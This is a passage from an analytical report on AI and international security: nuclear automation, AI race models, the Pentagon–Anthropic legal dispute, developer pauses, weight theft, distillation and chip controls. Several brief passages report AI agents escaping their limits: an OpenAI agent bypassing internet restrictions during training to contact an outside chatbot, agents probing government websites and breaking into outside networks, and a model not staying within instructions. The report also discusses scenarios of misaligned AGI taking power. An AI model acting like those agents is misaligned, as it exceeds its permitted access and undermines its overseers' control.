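Such a system can make a false alarm less dangerous. A leader who is sure that retaliation will follow even if he is killed does not have to launch on an uncertain warning. It may also strengthen a threat. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems can be more credible because people have less control over them. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could not make Soviet threats more credible to the United States.

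Little is known about Perimeter's present state. In 2011 the commander of Russia's strategic missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said that it existed and was on duty. Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, alluded to the dead hand during a public quarrel with Donald Trump in July 2025, and Trump responded by announcing that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. Neither statement reveals whether the system still needs a crew or whether Russia has added modern AI to it. A general-purpose model would be an odd choice for the job, because it requires a few simple checks that work every time.

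### North Korea's law on automatic retaliation

North Korea's law on nuclear forces, passed in September 2022, gives Kim Jong Un sole power to make decisions about nuclear weapons, with one exception. If an enemy attack endangers the command of the nuclear forces, they must strike back "automatically and immediately" according to a plan made in advance. This exception is probably meant to deter the United States and South Korea from trying to win a war by killing Kim at the start.

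"Automatically" could mean that officers, rather than a computer, launch the missiles, under sealed orders from Kim to fire if they lose contact with him. Such orders would be much easier for a poor country to arrange than a reliable network of sensors. Rendall and colleagues think that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and North Korea fits that description quite well. For now, though, the law is only evidence of what North Korea's leaders want others to believe.

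Sealed orders could be as dangerous as a machine because the law does not say how officers should decide that the command is in danger. They might mistake a power failure or a cyber attack on their communications for the start of an attempt to kill Kim. Better AI surveillance could add to the danger by making Kim easier to find, which would give him a reason to let more officers fire without asking him.

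## Does rivalry between states weaken the safeguards on AI?

Rivalry gives developers and governments reasons to accept more risk, and in 2026 some of them did. Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate, and the Pentagon punished the company for keeping two limits on military use. But OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after their agents broke into outside networks. It is clear in theory how a race could weaken safeguards, but the evidence that competition between states, and not just between companies, has done so is mostly indirect.

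### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

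A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and that all n teams have chosen the same safety level, s. One team considers lowering its safety level by a tiny amount, ε.

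- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. The more the teams' capabilities vary, the less likely it is that such a small change will decide the race.
- Winning is worth s·e more to the team than losing, because it gets s on average if it wins and s(1 − e) if a rival does. The gain is therefore ε·s·e/μ.
- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. This costs it ε/n.

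The team stops cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss, so s·e/μ = 1/n and s = μ/(n·e), or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Each team would gain by cutting precautions if all started above this level, or by adding them if all started below it. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

The table shows the results for μ = 1, including two versions of the model in which the teams know more.

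| Teams | Enmity (e) | Disaster if no team knows any capability | Disaster if each knows only its own | Disaster if everyone knows everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

In the model, disaster becomes more likely with more teams, more enmity and, more surprisingly, more knowledge of the teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak would seldom win with full precautions, so it loses little by cutting them. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, and it can take full precautions only if that lead is at least e, the level of enmity. Spying on a rival's laboratories could therefore make a race more dangerous, though Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also make it harder to build trust.

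### What the model assumes

The result depends heavily on how much speed a team gains by cutting precautions. If skill matters more, so that μ = 2, two teams that know nothing about their capabilities take full precautions even at e = 1. If skill matters less, so that μ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 75 percent. Real precautions differ in how much they slow a team down. Months of testing delay a release, but work that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful to an army.

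The model also assumes that every team judges the danger correctly. Suppose two teams both think the risk is 20 percent lower than it really is. With e = 1, the same reasoning then gives a 75 percent chance of disaster instead of 50 percent. With e = 0.5, it gives 25 percent instead of zero, so the zero in the table holds only if no team underestimates the risk.

Enmity depends partly on what people believe the winner could do. If a lead in AI is not decisive, the loser can tolerate coming second, and enmity is low. A politician who insists that a rival's victory would end freedom is arguing for high enmity. If the politician persuades the laboratories, they will take fewer precautions.

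This model has only one round and doesn't allow deals. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a later, simpler model to examine whether each side should race at all. They argue that a state can influence its rival's choice, a possibility the earlier model leaves out.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a well-documented case of a government pressing a developer to loosen its terms. Most of the facts below come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin treats nearly all of them as undisputed. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

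In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for the right to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not considered when they wrote the existing laws. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

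A contract for all lawful uses could cover autonomous weapons, because a Pentagon directive permits them under certain conditions.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and stop anyone connected with the department from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin observed that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

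Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

### The case against a supplier's veto

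The Pentagon's best argument is that the government, unlike a company, answers to voters for how it fights. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, adds that a supplier can endanger an operation by withholding or changing an essential technology, even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company for permission if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If so, a commander might have had to wait for the company's answer in the middle of a battle. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei told the Pentagon, before it took any action against the company, that Anthropic had no objection to that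 use.

But Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its limits. Once Claude runs on a military network, the company cannot change the model, switch it off or see what users ask. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before they approve it. The two limits were promises in a contract, and Claude would have answered a soldier's request that broke them unless its training led it to refuse.

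The government's case changed as this became clear. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk that the company might tamper with an update. His behaviour also cast doubt on how seriously he took the threat. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth made the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

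The objection to a supplier's veto gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy a different model, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a much weaker reason to forbid a company that makes aircraft parts from using Claude in its accounts department.

### Two laws and two rulings

On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for its criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the first law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". She set aside the designation under that law and granted a permanent injunction.

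The second law has a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. On 25 September a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had noble intentions (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), but the company's motives made no difference to the ruling.

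The court also cited cases in which Claude had refused government requests, even though Anthropic had later resolved them, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In one case, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying that the law does not apply to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

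This ruling could weaken safeguards at companies other than Anthropic. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its plans. A developer that trains a military model to refuse dangerous requests must now consider whether the Pentagon will call those refusals a security risk, so the safest commercial choice may be to train the model to refuse fewer requests.

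The case also shows one way that conflict between states can weaken safeguards. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the same court had earlier weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage the supply of vital AI "during an active military conflict". Courts tend to defer to the military in wartime, which is also when the military most wants to use AI without restrictions.

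Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now the second designation stands, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, but other federal agencies may use it.

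### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

Replacing Claude took about six months. Michael said on 10 September that roughly 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models, and that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said soldiers using Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. His remarks are the best public evidence that OpenAI's and xAI's models now run inside Maven, but he gave no test results and had a strong incentive to present the change as a success.

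The terms that Anthropic's rivals accepted are still partly secret, and OpenAI's account of its contract conflicts with reports of a broader "any lawful" wording. The limits OpenAI describes are nearly the same as those over which Anthropic lost its military business. If OpenAI is right, the Pentagon accepted roughly the same limits from OpenAI that it had refused from Anthropic, and the quarrel was mainly about who has the final say, or about politics. If the broader wording decides what the Pentagon may do, competition for its business has removed the limits. Amodei took the second view, calling OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in an internal message that the press obtained, though he was writing about a competitor that had just won business his company had lost.

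Rivalry with China seems to have been only a background factor. In January Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". But in Lin's account, neither Hegseth's ultimatum nor Michael's four-page justification relied on what China might do. Competition between American suppliers mattered more directly. Hegseth could do without Claude because other companies were ready to replace it.

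### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic also loosened a rule in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. The new version took effect on 24 February, the day of the meeting with Hegseth. Anthropic had previously promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It will no longer do so without a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company now relies more on published safety plans and risk reports. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon's pressure caused the change, and Anthropic had presumably been working on such a large rewrite for some time.

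The new rule is close to what the race model predicts when all competitors know each other's capabilities, because the leader's precautions then depend on the size of its lead. The rule also raises the question of what a binding promise would achieve. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider such a promise, but the rules of their model are enough to work out its effect.

If two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 do not know their capabilities, and one irrevocably commits itself to complete safety and is believed, the other does best by choosing a safety level of about 0.82. The second team then wins two-thirds of the time, and the chance of disaster falls from 50 to 12 percent. Even the team that made the promise is better off, because its chance of winning safely is one in three, compared with one in four if both race.

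When a third team has made no promise, the commitment lowers the chance of disaster only from 67 to 50 percent, and the committed team wins less than 4 percent of the time. It would have done better to race, with an 11 percent chance of winning safely. Anthropic has several strong competitors, and nobody could have forced it to keep its word, so its decision is easy to understand. But the decision removed one of the few public promises to stop.

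### The pauses of 2026

Later that year, developers did stop some work, mostly after their own systems had gone wrong. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI suspended for two weeks the trial-and-error training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted its outside cyber tests and suspended the riskier parts of its training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

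On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside the laboratories, an industry agreement on the pace of progress and international cooperation. Anthropic committed unilaterally to independent evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

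OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September, one of its agents bypassed internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The company said it would suspend all other training and testing of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its instructions in tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

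These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. If the American lead over China is four to seven months, as AISI's cyber tests of open-weight models suggest, a two-week pause would use up only about a tenth of it. The gaps between American companies are much smaller, and a rival in California may be able to catch up in two weeks. Competition between American companies is therefore probably a greater obstacle to short pauses than competition with China.

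### The White House accord

An agreement between the American companies could reduce that obstacle. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". Two weeks earlier, he had said the one guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

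Anthropic signed four days after the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation. The administration was therefore accepting the company's word on safety while telling military contractors that its product was a security risk.

The accord could help if the auditors convince each company that the others are taking the same precautions. In the race model, a team cuts its safety precautions because it expects its rivals to do the same. An auditor would change that expectation by checking training and publishing the findings, but not by reviewing paperwork alone. No Chinese company signed the accord, so it cannot reassure the American and Chinese governments about each other.

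### The arguments for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing before they reject it. By racing they mean making decisions about AI mainly in order to get to AGI before anyone else. The case rests on four assumptions:

1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. The state that controls it will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on which state that is.
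4. A rival is racing already or probably will.

Its supporters add that AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so every year of delay would postpone those benefits. They also argue that slowing down would do little to improve safety, because researchers need advanced models to learn how to control them. Findings from weak systems may not apply to strong ones, and strong systems might do some of the safety research themselves.

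Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the strategic argument as a table. The numbers show how good each outcome is for a state.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 4 | 2 |

The two states face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get a payoff of 2, although both would have got 3 if they had both held back.

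The argument about safety research is partly right, but it supports building advanced models, not rushing to build them. Researchers also need time to study each model before the next one arrives, and a race would take that time away.

### The arguments against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's main objection is that the table leaves out much of the cost. They list five ways in which racing could cause a catastrophe, by which they mean at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

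- An AGI with the wrong goals takes power.
- Whoever controls an obedient AGI uses it to dominate everyone else.
- A state goes to war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- Many smaller disruptions add up until society collapses.
- People hand over decisions to obedient systems bit by bit, until nobody is in charge.

These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to consider the others. As an illustration, if each had an independent 3 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 14 percent. Some of the danger would exist without a race, and nobody has measured how much a race would add.

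Even a moderate penalty for racing changes the strategic choice. Suppose racing lowers a state's payoff by 1.5 points. (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that only the order of their numbers matters, so this figure is also an illustration.) Racing now gives 2.5 if the rival holds back, less than the 3 from holding back too, and 0.5 if the rival races, still more than the 0 from holding back. The state should therefore race only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to race.

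The state's decision may also affect its rival's. If there is a 60 percent chance that the rival will race whatever the state does, racing is slightly better, with an average of 1.3 points against 1.2 for holding back. But if the state's decision to race raises that chance to 90 percent, racing averages only 0.7. Speeches and spending that a state justifies by pointing to a racing rival can therefore cause that rival to race. If racing takes more than 2 points off the state's score, holding back is better even when the rival is certain to race.

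Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that a state that races faces three dangers. It may lose, it may frighten its rival into a war, or people may lose control of the AI altogether. The third danger did not exist in earlier arms races. Even the winner could lose control of its AI, and being first would not protect it from a superintelligence that escaped. They therefore want the United States to improve AI safety both on its own and through cooperation, and to avoid provoking a race.

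A careful state would have a strong argument for racing if a rival were certain to race and coming first brought lasting dominance, because holding back would let a less careful state dominate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race. But the public evidence does not show that China is racing to AGI, and a decisive advantage over a nuclear power looks doubtful. The United States therefore seems able to accept safety measures that take weeks, such as testing a model thoroughly before release. A halt of a year or more would be much riskier without a similar commitment from Beijing.

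## How do powerful models spread from one state to others?

A powerful model can reach another state in three ways. Spies or criminals can steal its weights, a foreign developer can train its own model on the stronger model's answers, or the original developer can publish the weights. Publication is the easiest to document, because anyone can download the weights. American companies have reported many millions of suspicious exchanges between their models and Chinese developers, who dispute how much they gained. There seems to be no confirmed public case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights, though such a theft could stay secret for years.

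### What a thief needs

A thief who gets a model's weights avoids nearly all the cost of building it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs chips to run the model and must know its architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together. In 2024, running a model already cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. The architecture is hard to keep secret because many engineers must know it, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights.

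The size of a model's weights offers some protection against theft. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes and the company limits the servers that hold them to sending out one megabyte a second. Copying the weights would take 23 days, during which someone might notice. Under the same limit, the servers could answer about 2,500 customers at once, at 400 characters a second each. But a service with 2.5 million simultaneous customers needs a thousand times the capacity, and a thief who could use all of it would have the weights in just over half an hour. This may be why the experts RAND interviewed argued so heatedly about such limits, which some thought extremely useful and others thought ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

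A rival can also steal research methods, which would help it train its own model. RAND finds in a later study that these methods are harder to protect than weights because they exist in code, documents and people's memories, and can leak in a conversation.

### Security levels

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers of protection |
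| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can mount more than 100 a year | 4 |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | 8 |

RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, the highest security level. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Engineers have since begun to write detailed requirements for SL5 in a first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

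Laboratories do not publicly rate themselves on this scale, according to a speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4. If so, most could stop an ordinary criminal but not a determined intelligence service. This is one person's estimate, and security may have changed since the talk.

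The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. At least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time have already leaked irreversibly. RAND cites the leaks of Meta's first Llama model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024, but does not attribute either to a state.

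RAND's levels also assume that the attacker is foreign. A company would find it much harder to protect its weights from its own government if that government were willing to use state power against it. A Chinese laboratory could therefore hardly keep its weights from Beijing, and the PLA would need spies mainly to steal American weights.

### How distillation works

Distillation needs only the answers that a model gives to its customers. Companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how Chinese competitors allegedly did it with Claude:

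1. The developer gains access to the stronger model. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese laboratories used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.
2. It sends large numbers of requests aimed at one skill, such as programming.
3. It collects the answers, often with the reasoning written out, or has the stronger model grade the weaker one's work.
4. It trains the weaker model on this material.

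A model trained by distillation learns mainly what its developer asked the stronger model about. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the data company Sapien, describes distillation as transferring "selected capabilities" and says the resulting models remain less capable than the models they learn from.

The amount of text is also small. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 words), 3.4 million exchanges would yield 6.8 billion tokens, less than 0.1 percent of a 10-trillion-token training set. Distillation therefore can't replace pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. It is more useful in post-training, which improves the model at particular tasks.

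Anthropic thinks a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, because a developer that wants programming skill has no reason to collect examples of refusals. The company benefits from this argument, but the reasoning is sound. The new developer can still add its own restrictions. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write inoffensive answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its models to avoid such subjects.

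### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek of having more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude, Moonshot more than 3.4 million, and MiniMax more than 13 million. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Just Security reports that OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

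The alleged campaigns then grew. Anthropic told senators that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 fake accounts between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). If the campaign lasted the full three months, each account averaged about 13 exchanges a day, no more than a busy programmer might send, so Anthropic has to look for patterns across many accounts. By September it had counted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, and Anthropic's totals may overlap.

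The most public dispute concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot introduced on 16 July. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. The Treasury secretary had already raised the possibility of sanctions against companies that stole American technology, as Hamit (2026) reports in *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*.

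Moonshot replied that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. Beijing rejects such accusations in general and says that American firms use similar practices. Several researchers pointed out that Washington had offered no evidence, according to *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). Others doubted that Fable could have been K3's main source because it was so recent. A pseudonymous commentator quoted in NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* claimed that Moonshot was already testing K3 in April or May.

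Some independent evidence suggests that Moonshot's training data for K3 contained text from Claude. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. The finding does not show which version of Claude wrote the text, or whether Moonshot extracted it secretly or picked it up from the internet.

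Later reporting casts more doubt on Moonshot's denial. A person familiar with the company told Reuters in November that safeguards against distillation had slowed its work, and that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). The source is anonymous, and the claim concerns models after K3. But if it is true, answers from American models were valuable enough to Moonshot that losing them caused delays.

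### What Chinese military researchers distilled

On 31 July, Reuters published a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, had collected many of them. NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*, which carries the full report, describes four cases of distillation.

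| Institution | American model it used | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare | GPT-3.5 | Summarise software code, to train a model that runs inside military networks |
| North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry | Claude 3 Haiku | Produce training data for software that monitors and moderates social media |
| The PLA's National University of Defense Technology | None named | Shrink an image-processing model to fit on drones |
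| Academy of Military Sciences | None named | Recognise targets in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines |

The American models in these cases were old or small. GPT-3.5 powered ChatGPT at its launch in November 2022, more than two years before the military unit published its paper in 2025. Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, was the smallest model of its generation. In the drone and naval cases, the researchers used distillation to fit a narrow image-recognition program onto a small computer.

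Sunny Cheung of Jamestown, who analysed more than 60 of the papers, argues that Chinese military scientists are systematically capturing the reasoning of Western models for surveillance, cyber warfare and tactical decisions. The papers are evidence of what researchers are trying to do, but not that a PLA unit uses the results in operations. Some Chinese researchers also see distillation as a threat to themselves. In January, a team at the Army Engineering University proposed ways to stop others from copying a model through its public answers.

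### Why followers publish their weights

The company with the best model can charge for exclusive access, but one that is slightly behind has less to sell and may gain more by giving its model away. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that Chinese developers gave up revenue in return for trust, brand recognition and users around the world. Publishing a model can also reduce the leader's earnings, leaving it less to spend on its next model. The announcement of K3 alone set off a fall in American technology shares, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*.

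Publishing a model's weights also helps a company that is short of chips. Within days of K3's launch, Moonshot had to stop accepting new users because it lacked computing power. Customers who download the weights supply their own computing power. The Chinese state gains foreign users who rely on Chinese technology, without paying for the data centres that serve them.

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot choose who uses them or recall them. Meta's licence for Llama prohibited military use, but in 2024 Reuters found that researchers from Chinese institutions, including the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had used a version of it to build ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence (Pomfret and Pang, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). Meta could do little beyond calling the use unauthorised. ChatBIT may have been of little use, since its builders trained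 it on only 100,000 military dialogues and did not say whether anyone had put it into service. The PLA has since asked suppliers for published Chinese models, and Russian developers adapt both Chinese and Western ones.

Even after a frontier model is published, few people have the hardware to run it. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the learned numbers in its weights. Storing them at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips, and running the model would take more. A ministry or large company can afford that hardware, and a criminal group might rent it, but most people will use such a model through someone else's servers.

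### How long a capability stays exclusive

Open-weight models are catching up. NDTV reports that they now lag by four to seven months in AISI's cyber tests, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

Suppose a laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it to selected customers in March. By AISI's estimate, an open model would match it between July and October. The laboratory, its government and its customers would have exclusive use of the capability for six to nine months after the model was finished. They could repair a great deal of software in that time, but building a new fleet of submarines or a national missile defence would take much longer.

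Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step network attack in April 2026. If the lag held, an open model should have been able to complete it between August and November. But AISI measured the lag on easier tasks, and followers may take longer on the hardest ones. A similar score on a cyber test is also weak evidence of a model's ability to plan a campaign or design a weapon.

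### Chip controls and smuggling

Export controls on chips are meant to slow the training of rival models. The United States both loosened and tightened them in 2026. In January it began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, instead of normally refusing them (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). In June, reportedly to avoid friction with Beijing, the administration held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, although an official panel had approved the additions (Stan, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, 2026).

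Chinese companies have also looked for chips outside China. Reuters asked whether some had acquired Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, according to Quartz (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) responded on 31 May that companies headquartered in China need a licence wherever they operate. Kratsios alleged in July that Moonshot had acquired servers with restricted GB300 chips and used others in Thailand. Nvidia's chief executive disputed the White House's account (Stan 2026, *White House*).

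In November the US government blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies on suspicion of diverting chips to China. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thinks the listing will have almost no effect because it omits a clause covering chips made abroad. However, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Tom's Hardware) reports that a separate worldwide rule already covers the most advanced ones.

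Companies can use restricted chips without importing them by renting computing power abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for certain overseas data centres that provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100 chips. Existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). In three months, 750 chips would provide less than 190 chip-years of computing. RAND cites an estimate that training GPT-4 took thousands of chip-years, though on older chips. The threshold therefore allows modest projects without a licence, but is too low for training a frontier model in a reasonable time.

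The rule may already be causing delays. An anonymous insider told Reuters that it could push Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November, into 2027. Another predicted that Moonshot's usual six months between major releases could become a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power, though the company is looking for more capacity in Europe. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, while Chinese companies become less dependent on foreign suppliers. Much depends on whether Huawei's chips can sustain long training runs, which Paul Triolo, a consultant, expects to become clear in 2027.

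Chip controls can therefore delay the spread of powerful models by months, and perhaps longer if Huawei's chips perform worse than expected. They don't stop other states from using models whose weights are already public, because running these models takes far less computing power than training them did.

### Staged access

Under staged access, a developer gives its strongest capabilities to vetted users first and offers everyone else a restricted version. Anthropic does this with Mythos and Fable, and OpenAI with Astra's cyber capabilities. Selected defenders can then look for flaws before attackers have an equally good model. The approach also hinders distillation, because competitors can't train on attacks that the public model refuses to write.

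Staged access works only while the company keeps the weights secure and competitors remain behind. If the company admits mainly American agencies and large businesses, foreign hospitals and small water utilities may get no protection before attackers catch up. Admitting more organisations would help them but also give spies more accounts to compromise.

### Secrecy and release

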